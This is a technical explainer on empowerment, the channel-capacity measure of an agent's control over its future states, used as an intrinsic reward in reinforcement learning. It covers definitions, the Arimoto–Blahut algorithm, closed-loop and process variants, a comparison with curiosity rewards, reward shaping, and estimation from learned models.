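# Empowerment as an intrinsic reward computed from an agent's learned model

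## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is an information-theoretic quantity that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine its future states. It depends only on the agent's possible actions and their consequences, so the agent can compute it without being given a goal. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general-purpose drive for animals and machines. Machine-learning researchers have since used it as a reward for agents that have no task. In AI safety, it is relevant both as a relative of formal definitions of power and as something an assistant might try to increase for the person it helps.

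### Agents, states and rewards

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a simulated creature on a grid. A state s is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do in that state. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. In a deterministic world, taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

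A reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and a reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. A designer usually decides what earns reward, such as a point for winning or a penalty for falling over. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is useful in practice because many environments offer external rewards rarely or not at all. The idea comes from psychology, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, borrow the psychologists' definition of intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfaction rather than for a separate consequence. Curiosity is a familiar example, but it differs from empowerment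 in ways that matter later.

### One drive in place of many

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv began by objecting that designers have to build a new utility function for each system and task. The same difficulty seems to arise in nature. *Empowerment*, their companion paper from the same year, lists three things that different creatures might pursue: sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee, and money for a person. Each gives the creature more options. A well-fed bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a rich person can do more things. Othello players similarly came to value mobility, the number of moves open to them, as a sign of a good position.

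The biological argument is that evolution adapts behaviour slowly. Its main signal is death, populations are small next to the number of possible behaviours, and a single wrong action can be fatal. An animal would do better with a drive that gave it immediate feedback about its present situation. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted this drive to be local, so that an agent could compute it without knowing the whole world or a long history, and universal, so that the same formula would apply to any body in any niche. Salge and colleagues quote a similar, earlier maxim by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

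That organisms behave this way is still a hypothesis. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) write in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first eight years of work, that neither their chapter nor the wider literature settles the question. They also note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state its designer wants unless that state is a highly empowered one.

A usable measure of empowerment has to count the distinguishable results of an agent's actions and discount them for unreliability. Information theory already had such a measure. Counting the available actions is not enough, because different actions can have the same result, as when a reader turns a page with the left hand or the right and sees the same text. One action can also have different results on different occasions, in which case the agent has less control than the count suggests.

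### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values x. It expresses how uncertain someone is about X before observing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Cowell (2017), in *On the Computation of the Shannon Capacity of a Discrete Channel*, goes through Claude Shannon's proof that no other formula, apart from a change of unit, meets a short list of natural requirements. One of them is that uncertainty should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. Another is that breaking a choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged.

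The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

This is how many bits knowing one variable tells about the other, on average. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

A channel is anything that turns an input X into an output Y with set probabilities p(y | x), like a noisy telephone line. The mutual information between input and output depends partly on the channel and partly on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case:

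C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Capacity is also the practical limit on reliable communication. With long enough codes, a sender can transmit at any rate below C with as few errors as desired, but not at rates above C. This is Shannon's noisy coding theorem, which Roweis (2006) previews in *Channel Capacity*.

### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to its later state:

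E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's starting state, A is a sequence of K actions, and S′ is the state after the last action. K is the horizon. E(s) is the largest possible mutual information between the actions and the final state, over all ways of choosing the actions.

The 2005 papers define empowerment slightly differently. Their channel ends at the agent's sensor, which makes no difference if the sensor measures the full state. Their formula also does not specify a starting state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) added one in *Keep Your Options Open*, and Mohamed and Rezende write the definition in the form above.

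The maximisation varies the source distribution p(a) to score a state, not to set the agent's policy. E(s) reflects what the agent could do from s, whether or not it does it, just as a spare key gives someone more options even if they never use it. An agent that seeks high empowerment computes E for the states it might move to and heads for those where E is higher, or it treats E as a reward and plans ahead. Salge and colleagues stress that such an agent does not act according to the distribution that achieves the maximum.

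Choosing the source distribution freely also makes empowerment a causal measure. Mutual information by itself is symmetric and can reflect mere correlation. Umbrellas, for example, carry information about rain without causing it. But empowerment is calculated with actions drawn from a random source that is independent of everything else in the world. As Klyubin and colleagues explain, any dependence between these actions and the later state must therefore be caused by the actions.

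### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world the formula becomes very simple. The action sequence settles the final state, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′), the entropy of the final state alone. Entropy is largest when all the possibilities are equally likely. The agent can arrange that by picking one sequence for each state it can reach and choosing evenly among those. So

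E(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable from s in K steps)

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv illustrated this on a square grid. The agent has five moves: a step in one of four directions, or staying put. In the open, K moves can take it to any of the 2K² + 2K + 1 cells whose horizontal and vertical distances from it add up to K or less. With K = 5 this makes 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment. In a corner, where a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, it can reach only 21 cells and empowerment drops to 4.39 bits. Halfway along a straight wall, it can reach 36 cells (5.17 bits). An agent with this reward would therefore leave the corner and then the wall without being told about either.

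Even without noise, maximising over source distributions affects the result. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five moves but only 61 cells where they can end, and the sequences are spread very unevenly across those cells. 221 sequences lead back to the starting cell, while only one (north five times) leads to the cell five steps north. An agent that chose evenly among sequences would mostly finish near where it began, and the mutual information would be 5.07 bits instead of the maximum of 5.93. Mohamed and Rezende show that the best source distribution in a deterministic world weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same state. The agent then has a 1 in 61 chance of ending in each reachable cell.

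The state can include more than the agent's own position. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment beside it falls slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. The formula was the same in both cases, and only the box's behavior changed. If the agent's sensor does not register the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. In a 10 × 10 maze, ten-step empowerment tended to be high in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze, though the match was rough. They also suggest that a designer could add a predator without adding a penalty for dying, because all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore zero.

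### A switch that sometimes fails

When the outcomes of actions are noisy, counting the states an agent can reach is not enough to measure its empowerment. Take a switch with two positions and a horizon of one action. The agent sets the switch up or down, and it ends in the chosen position nine times in ten and in the other position one time in ten.

Suppose the agent chooses up and down equally often. Then both final positions are equally likely and H(S′) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the agent's choice is still a little unsure of the result, and this remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a one-in-ten chance:

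H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

Because the switch is equally unreliable in both directions, choosing each position equally often conveys the most information. Empowerment is therefore 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits. By the coding theorem, a person who worked the switch 1,000 times could send a message of roughly 530 bits to someone watching it.

A switch that always works gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, which is two. A switch that works half the time gives 0 bits, because its final position doesn't depend on what the agent chose. Between these extremes, the loss of empowerment is far from proportional to the failure rate, and a failure rate of 10% already removes nearly half of it. A switch that always ends in the wrong position also gives 1 bit, because the agent can get either result by choosing the opposite, and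 empowerment doesn't include any preference between up and down.

Choosing actions with equal probability does not always maximize mutual information. Suppose that one action always gives outcome A, while the other gives A or B with equal chance. If the agent uses both equally often, B occurs a quarter of the time. The entropy of the outcome is then 0.811 bits, of which 0.5 is noise from the second action, so the mutual information is 0.311 bits. If the agent uses the second action only 2/5 of the time, B occurs a fifth of the time, the entropy falls to 0.722 bits and the noise to 0.4, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.322 bits. The second action is the only way to get B, but each use of it adds uncertainty, so the best source distribution includes it less than half the time. The gain is small here, but on the open grid the same kind of correction added most of a bit.

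### Finding the maximum

For a channel with a finite number of inputs and outputs there is a standard method, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. Salge and colleagues set it out for empowerment:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability. Another starting point will do as long as no probability is zero, because the method can never bring a zero back.
2. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)], where the sum runs over final states and p(s′ | s) is the chance of ending in s′ under the current source distribution. The number d(a) is large when the results of a stand out from the average result.
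3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Recompute the d values. Their average under the new probabilities is the current estimate of empowerment. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate stops changing by more than some small threshold.

In the two-action example, the sure action starts with d = 0.415 and the uncertain one with d = 0.208. The probability of the uncertain action falls from 0.5 to 0.464 after one round and to 0.441 after two. The estimate rises from 0.311 to 0.317 to 0.320 bits, and the distance between the uncertain action's probability and its correct value, 0.4, shrinks by a little over a third each round. At the maximum, both actions have d = 0.322, which is the capacity. For any channel, all the inputs used by the best source distribution have the same d, and no unused input has a higher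 one.

In a deterministic world, one round starting from equal weights is enough, because the update produces the weights that Mohamed and Rezende derived. Noise requires more rounds, but their number is rarely the obstacle. Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, cite Arimoto's guarantee that with m inputs the error after t rounds is at most on the order of log(m)/t, and they derive a faster, exponential rate for reaching any fixed tolerance. The inputs here are action sequences, so log(m) grows only in proportion to the horizon.

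Each round takes on the order of m × n operations, where n is the number of outputs, and m quickly becomes very large because an agent with N actions has N^K sequences to consider. With five actions, this is 3,125 sequences at K = 5, about 9.8 million at K = 10 and about 95 trillion at K = 20. Mohamed and Rezende put the total number of operations on the order of N^K × S² for a world with S states, and S grows exponentially with the number of objects that can move independently. In a deterministic world, a program can instead list the reachable states one step at a time and discard duplicates. On the open grid, it finds only 841 cells at K = 20. This shortcut doesn't work in a noisy world, because two sequences with the same most likely ending may still differ in how reliably they reach it. The method also requires the transition probabilities as an input, which an agent in an unfamiliar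 world has to learn first.

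## Which empowerment, and how it differs from curiosity

Several quantities are called empowerment. All of them measure the information shared between what an agent does and what happens afterwards, but they can rank the same two situations in opposite orders.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment as defined above is the maximum mutual information between actions and future states, taken over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. Effective empowerment is the same mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it on-policy empowerment and notes that it never exceeds the maximum.

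A reliable two-position switch gives 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that always sets it to "up" has zero effective empowerment, because an action that never varies carries no information, while an agent that tosses a coin each time gets the full bit. A reward based on effective empowerment therefore rewards an agent both for reaching states that offer control and for acting unpredictably in them. Rewarding unpredictability tends to conflict with pursuing a goal. As Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) observe in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, someone who pursues a known goal efficiently tends not to act randomly, and their actions then generate no information.

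### Fixed plans and plans that respond

The standard definition, called open-loop empowerment, treats K actions as one choice made at the start, and the agent carries out the whole sequence whatever happens. In closed-loop versions, each action can depend on what the agent has seen so far.

Suppose a gust pushes a robot left or right on a narrow bridge, with equal chance. The robot must step the other way or fall into the water. If it gets across, it picks one of eight doors. If it fixes its plan before the gust, it steps the wrong way half the time, whichever door it planned to choose, so its empowerment is half of log₂ 8, or 1.5 bits. If it can see the gust before stepping, it can reliably bring about any of nine endings (the eight doors and the water), so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

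Feedback also makes an agent's influence harder to measure. Once actions respond to the world, mutual information can arise because the world influences the agent. In Belikov's example, a dealer draws random cards and stacks them on a table while a robot waves left for red and right for black. Anyone who looks through the stack afterwards can work out every move the robot made. The mutual information between the robot's moves and the stack grows by one bit per card, although the robot has no influence on the cards.

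Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this effect. If state S_t follows action A_t, then

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁…A_t ; S_t | S₁…S_{t−1})

where the sum runs over the steps t, and everything is conditional on the starting state. Each term is what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already reveal. In the card example the earlier states determine the robot's moves, so every term is zero. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build on a conservation law: the mutual information between the two sequences is the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to later actions. They use the flow from observations to actions to define an agent's plasticity, and all of the card-copying robot's bits belong there.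 They credit Philippe Capdepuy with the closed-loop definition of empowerment, which is the largest directed information that any responsive policy could produce.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define a different closed-loop quantity. Process empowerment is the maximum, over all responsive policies, of

I(S_K ; S₁…S_{K−1}, A₁…A_K | s)

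Process empowerment is the mutual information between the final state and everything the agent did and saw on the way there. The main test is a grid with a narrow corridor, a three-step bridge with water on both sides, and open space beyond. Noise sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and an agent in the water can no longer act. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent that always moves towards higher values stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises all the way across. The two are equal without noise, and the gap between them widens as noise increases. In a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, open-loop empowerment steered the agent around the trap when there was no noise but failed at a noise level of 0.2, where process empowerment still worked.

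Process empowerment's weakness is that it also counts what the agent merely saw. Suppose a coin lands in view at the first step and is still there at the second. What the agent sees at the first step predicts what it sees at the second, so process empowerment is 1 bit even if the agent can't touch the coin. Tiomkin and his co-authors acknowledge that noise enters their measure this way. They kept the definition because a variant of the Arimoto–Blahut method can compute it, and they had no equally convenient algorithm for a version that counts only the effect of actions.

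### Where the channel starts and ends

The output of the channel can be the final state or the whole trajectory. For example, over five steps, an agent in a two-cell cupboard can choose its cell at every step, while an agent on a railway platform with eight trains chooses one train and then has no further choices. Measured by the final state, the cupboard gives 1 bit and the platform gives 3. Measured by the trajectory, the cupboard gives 5 bits, because it allows 2⁵ trajectories, and the platform still gives 3. The final-state measure captures how far an agent's choices can take it, while the trajectory measure also rewards having many different paths. On the open grid, counting trajectories raises five-step empowerment from 5.93 to 11.61 bits.

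The input can also be a skill instead of an action. A skill is a label that the agent picks at the start, and each label stands for a policy that can respond to events. On the windy bridge, nine skills, one for each ending, give the full 3.17 bits. Ordinary mutual information is enough here because the agent picks the label before the gust, so the label can't depend on the gust. But the number of skills limits the result. With four skills, the agent has at most 2 bits, however many doors there are. The value also depends on which skills the agent has learned, so it measures the agent's competence as well as its situation.

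### Horizon and sensors

Belikov describes a small world in which the agent takes two actions, each 0 or 1. It observes 0 until both are done, and then observes 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. At the start, one-step empowerment is zero because the first action has no visible effect, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit. An agent with a one-step horizon would therefore assign no value to a situation that it could fully control in two steps.

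A horizon can also be too long. In the 10 × 10 maze of Klyubin and colleagues, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls around each cell. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and depended on the wider layout. With a horizon long enough to reach all 100 cells from anywhere, every cell would have an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another.

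Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can observe. Klyubin and his co-authors describe an agent that has a hundred possible actions but always perceives the same result. Its empowerment is zero, whatever else those actions do. Someone who posts letters and never hears back might change many lives, but the letters add nothing to their empowerment. If replies arrive after a week, the letters count only when the horizon is at least that long. A designer who chooses what the agent's state includes therefore also chooses which kinds of influence it will value, as with the pushable box that raised empowerment only when the agent's sensor registered it.

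### A screen of noise beside a lever

Curiosity rewards pay an agent for meeting or learning something new. To compare them with empowerment, imagine an agent that can stand in front of a screen or beside a lever, and that observes only the object in front of it. The screen shows one of 256 patterns, drawn at random at every step whatever the agent does. The lever has four positions and always goes where the agent puts it. A third object is a screen with a refresh button, which draws a new random pattern when the agent presses it and otherwise keeps the old one. The agent already knows how all three work. These are the rewards in bits:

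| Reward | Random screen | Screen with button | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, per step | 8 | 8 for each press | 0 |
| Information gain about how the object works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of future paths, per step | 8 | up to 8 | up to 2 |
| One-step empowerment | 0 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Two-step process empowerment | 0 | 8 | 2 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep getting reward from the screen indefinitely. Even a perfect model gives each pattern a probability of only 1/256, so practice never reduces the error. Machine-learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to confusing randomness with uncertainty that more data would remove.

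A novelty reward, which is higher for unfamiliar states, has a similar weakness. An agent would eventually become familiar with 256 patterns, but not with the noise in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), where half of a grid world shows 200 random binary values that change on every visit. In a maze experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty reward spent roughly two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained with a goal-based method.

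Information gain rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty about how the world works. The agent seeks out both objects at first, but stops once it has learned that the patterns are random and the lever is reliable.

Causal entropic forces push a system towards states from which its future paths have high entropy, whether the agent or chance selects the path, so they push it towards the random screen rather than the lever. The contrast with empowerment is clearest in a related proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, discussed in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025). Its reward includes H(S′ | s, a), the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. Empowerment subtracts this term from H(S′ | s), the uncertainty before the action is known. In front of the screen both terms are 8 bits, so empowerment is zero. At the lever,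 H(S′ | s) is 2 bits and H(S′ | s, a) is 0, so empowerment is 2 bits.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes a grid with a similar choice between two rooms. In one room, every action moved the agent to a random cell of that room. In the other, the agent could move freely. An agent that maximised plasticity went to the noisy room, where its empowerment would have been zero.

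In the harder case of the button, the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. *CIG* (2026) uses screens of this kind to test exploration methods. One-step empowerment is just under 1 bit, for the choice between a new picture and the old one, so it is still higher for the lever. Process empowerment is higher for the button. If the agent presses the button and then waits, the picture it saw after the first step perfectly predicts the final one, which counts as 8 bits of process empowerment.

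The agent's preference for the lever also depends on estimating empowerment accurately. Suppose it tries each of four actions once in front of the random screen. It will probably see four different patterns and estimate 2 bits of empowerment, the same as for a lever with four positions. It would have to repeat the actions to learn that they made no difference to the screen.

Even with perfect estimates, an agent rewarded for empowerment could get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings, as Belikov points out. A dial with 1,000 settings provides almost 10 bits of empowerment, and unlike a curiosity reward, this value doesn't fade as the agent masters the dial. But an agent that has never touched the dial can't count it as something it controls, so it needs some reason to explore before its empowerment estimate is useful.

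### From a number to behaviour

An agent's behavior depends on its rule for selecting actions as well as its formula for empowerment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates this rule from the objective that evaluates possible futures, and the same objective can work with different rules.

A greedy agent always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. It needs only local information, but it won't cross a region of low empowerment to reach one with higher empowerment.

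An agent that maximises the sum of its empowerment over time may cross states of low empowerment to reach a state where it is higher. Future rewards are usually discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose the agent is in a state with 3 bits of empowerment and could cross two states with 1 bit each to reach one with 5 bits and remain there. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 for staying and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 42.4 for crossing, so the agent crosses. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 6 for staying and 4 for crossing, so it stays.

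Summing effective empowerment gives different behaviour again, because the agent has to vary its actions. Lucas and Precup illustrate this with a world of two states and two actions, where the agent has control in only one state. Always staying in that state would preserve the agent's control but never use it, so the policy that maximises the sum stays two-thirds of the time and leaves one-third of the time.

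If the agent also has a task, it matters how the designer combines the two rewards. Suppose the agent is in a hall where its empowerment is 3 bits, and it can earn 10 points by delivering a parcel, which ends the episode. If the designer adds one point per bit at each step and γ = 0.9, staying in the hall is worth 30 points, so the agent never delivers the parcel. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note more generally that adding intermediate rewards to help an agent learn often leads to unexpected errors.

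Potential-based shaping avoids this one. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for any move from s to s′ without changing which policies are optimal, where Φ is a fixed function of the state (zero once the episode has ended). Over a whole episode the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. With empowerment as Φ, loitering in the hall earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 points per step, or −3 in total. Delivering the parcel earns −3 from the shaping term and 10 from the task. The difference is 10 points, exactly as it was without empowerment.

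Shaping can speed up learning by giving earlier feedback, but it can't replace a task. If the shaping term is the only reward, all policies score the same and the agent has no reason to seek empowerment. The guarantee also requires Φ to depend on the state alone, so it doesn't cover a reward for effective empowerment, which depends on the action and on a policy that changes as the agent learns.

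## Computing empowerment from a learned model

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) can train a model on its own experience and use the model's predictions, p̂(s′ | s, a), instead. The rest of the formula stays the same, but the result now depends directly on the model and only indirectly on the world. Unlike a point for winning a game, an empowerment reward can therefore change when the agent retrains its model, even if the environment hasn't changed.

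The simplest model is a table of counts. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use one to check a neural-network estimator. They divide the number of times action a led from s to s′ by the number of times the agent took a in s, and compute the mutual information from these fractions. This works if the same states keep recurring. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same angles and speeds, so it needs a model that generalises from similar states. It also needs a way to compute capacity over continuous outcomes.

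### Gaussian processes and random samples

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, combined a learned model with the Arimoto–Blahut method. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Learn to predict one step ahead with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a regression method that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs, and it returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. Jung and his co-authors train a separate one for each action and each state variable, which makes ten for a pendulum with two variables (angle and speed) and five possible torques.
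2. Predict several steps ahead by feeding the mean of each prediction into the next.
3. For each action sequence, draw 200 random outcomes from the predicted distribution. An average over these samples replaces the sum over final states in d(a).
4. Run the Arimoto–Blahut updates until the estimate settles.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation because the program evaluates every sample under every action sequence. Five torques over three steps make 125 sequences. With 200 samples per sequence, the program makes 125 × 125 × 200, or about 3.1 million, evaluations for each state the agent scores. The experiments therefore used horizons of only three to five actions. In the harder tasks, each action lasted several simulation steps, so the horizon covered more time without requiring more evaluations.

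Jung and colleagues first tested the capacity calculation with the true dynamics and a greedy agent. In the pendulum task, the motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent swung it back and forth until it reached the top, then balanced it there. The pendulum followed nearly the same path as under a controller optimised to reach the top quickly. A simulated bicycle stayed upright from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures began where recovery was physically impossible. In one case, sampling error meant that the rider recovered from a roll to one side but not from its mirror image, and using more samples removed the difference. An acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint, swung up into a handstand and held it. This result is weaker evidence because the experimenters had given the agent a balancing action designed for the handstand.

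The experiments with the learned model covered only the pendulum. The agent settled into balancing it after 3 episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm given an explicit cost for being away from the top, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. Much of this gap is probably due to the models rather than the rewards, because the Gaussian processes generalised between neighbouring states, while RMAX had to try every action in essentially every cell of its grid. Once trained, RMAX performed somewhat better on the explicit cost than the empowerment agent.

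### Gradients through the model

Listing action sequences is impractical when actions are continuous and have many dimensions. In 2017, Maximilian Karl and colleagues instead used a neural network to represent the source distribution and a decoder to infer the action from the states before and after it. The decoder's accuracy gives a variational lower bound on the mutual information. Because the learned model is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in the action would change the predicted state, and therefore the bound. It can then follow this gradient to improve the source distribution without trying the actions in the world. However, the gradient is computed through the model, so errors in the model's derivatives also misdirect the search.

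### The Gaussian channel

For one kind of continuous channel, there is an exact formula for capacity. Suppose that

S′ = G(s)A + noise

where A lists all the controls over the horizon, G(s) is a matrix that gives the effect of each control on each state variable, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The agent also has a limited power P, the average total of its squared controls. Without that limit it could drown out the noise, and capacity would be infinite.

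A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits any such matrix into separate one-dimensional channels with gains σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The agent divides its power among them:

E(s) = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²pᵢ), with pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = P

The best division of power is pᵢ = max(ν − 1/σᵢ², 0), where ν is the number that makes the powers add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling. If each channel is a compartment with its floor at height 1/σᵢ², and someone pours in an amount P of water, then ν is the water level and pᵢ is the depth in compartment i.

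For example, a boat might move two units per unit of forward thrust and one unit per unit of sideways thrust. The floors are then at 1/4 and 1. With a power of 2.75, the water rises to 2, so the agent puts 1.75 into forward thrust and 1 into sideways thrust. Empowerment is ½ log₂ 8 + ½ log₂ 2 = 2 bits, compared with 1.97 bits for an equal split and 1.79 for forward thrust alone. If the power is 0.75 or less, the water does not rise above the higher floor, and the best source distribution puts no power into sideways thrust.

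Earlier researchers derived G(s) from known equations of motion. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, learn it from experience, in a method called Latent-GCE. The agent records where it started, which actions it took and where it ended up. A neural network takes the starting state and outputs a matrix, and training adjusts the network until the matrix times the actions matches the final state. For images, further networks first compress the pictures and the action sequences into short lists of numbers, called latent representations, between which the relation is roughly linear. The agent then computes the singular values and the capacity, and an ordinary reinforcement learner uses the result as its reward. (The paper prints σ where the formula above has σ². The square is right for unit noise, because a gain of σ multiplies power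 by σ².)

All the methods that Zhao and colleagues compared could bring a ball to the middle of a box, where it has the most room to move. Only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum, which it could also do from 64 × 64-pixel images. Karl's estimator produced a roughly correct but less smooth map of empowerment for the pendulum. The reference map was a linear approximation, which favours a linear method such as Latent-GCE. Latent-GCE also kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing, using a horizon of 64 steps.

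Latent-GCE has done less well in larger worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, point out that the method needs experience of many different action sequences in the regions where empowerment is high, which becomes harder to collect as the number of dimensions grows. In their tests, a four-legged robot trained with Latent-GCE barely moved from its starting place. When the reward covered only control over a football, the robot sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into the corner of the arena, where the robot can do little with it. Their method estimates empowerment from learned skills instead.

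### The noise that the designer adds

In a deterministic world with continuous states, different actions lead to slightly different outcomes. An observer with perfect precision could tell them all apart, so capacity would be infinite, or the logarithm of the number of action sequences if that number is finite. Designers therefore add noise to the final state, which sets how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. Jung and colleagues chose the amount of noise by trial and error. With too little, nearly every state has the maximum empowerment, and with too much, the agent can't distinguish the effects of its actions.

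*C-STEP* (2026) argues that the choice of noise level doesn't affect which states score highest, because the added noise subtracts the same amount from every state's score. That is a good approximation when the state has one dimension and the noise is small. With more dimensions, the noise level can reverse a ranking, because finer resolution (less noise) favours several weaker controls over one strong one. For example, with a total power of 1, one state might have a gain of 4 in a single direction and another might have gains of 1.5 in two directions. With a noise variance of 1, the first state scores 2.04 bits and the second 1.09. With a variance of 0.01, the first scores 5.32 bits and the second 6.83.

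### Why these agents balance things

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, explain why empowerment keeps leading agents to unstable positions. They assume that the agent's actions are weak and use the chain rule to calculate how much a small push now changes the state later. The result is a product of matrices, one for each time step in between. This product, the sensitivity matrix, serves as G(s), and water-filling gives the capacity.

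For example, gravity pulls a one-metre pendulum back if it is nudged while hanging straight down, but adds to the nudge if the pendulum is balanced upright. After half a second, the same nudge has moved the upright pendulum about 2.3 times as far as the hanging one, which gives the agent up to log₂ 2.3 = 1.2 extra bits of empowerment. Lyapunov exponents measure how quickly small differences grow in a system. Tiomkin and colleagues show that a version of these exponents, restricted to directions in which the agent can push, is a special case of a generalised empowerment. Their framework also includes a form of causal entropic forces that counts only the variety the agent's own action creates.

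With a horizon of half a second, the agent built by Tiomkin and his co-authors drove a pendulum back and forth at full torque for about 13 seconds, then balanced it with very small corrections. It also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a cart. The agent had the exact equations of motion, though Tiomkin and his co-authors expect that a learned model of the nearby dynamics would be enough. The success should generalise only to tasks like these, where the goal happens to be the most sensitive point in the system. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment would not hold a pole at an arbitrary slant.

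The linear approximation describes the effects of actions close to the one it starts from, which is usually no action. A stiff door, for example, might not move under a light push but open under a hard one. Its sensitivity to small pushes is zero, so the method treats the door as adding nothing to the agent's empowerment, even though the agent could easily open it.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its controller considers many candidate action sequences, computes the linear approximation around each, and carries out the first action of the sequence that does best. It needs only first derivatives of the dynamics, whereas the usual controller follows the gradient of empowerment and so needs second derivatives. In simulation, a hopper using the new controller recovered from a fall and settled into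 a crouch, which offered more control than standing straight. With the usual controller, the hopper oscillated and failed to recover. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the weak-action approximation to several agents whose actions interfere with one another.

### Predicting less than the whole world

A model that predicts everything the agent will see may be much harder to learn than the model empowerment requires. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) includes a test world in which an agent moves across a coloured pattern, and every pixel of the pattern changes after each action. No model can predict the next pattern, but the agent only needs to know that its actions determine its position.

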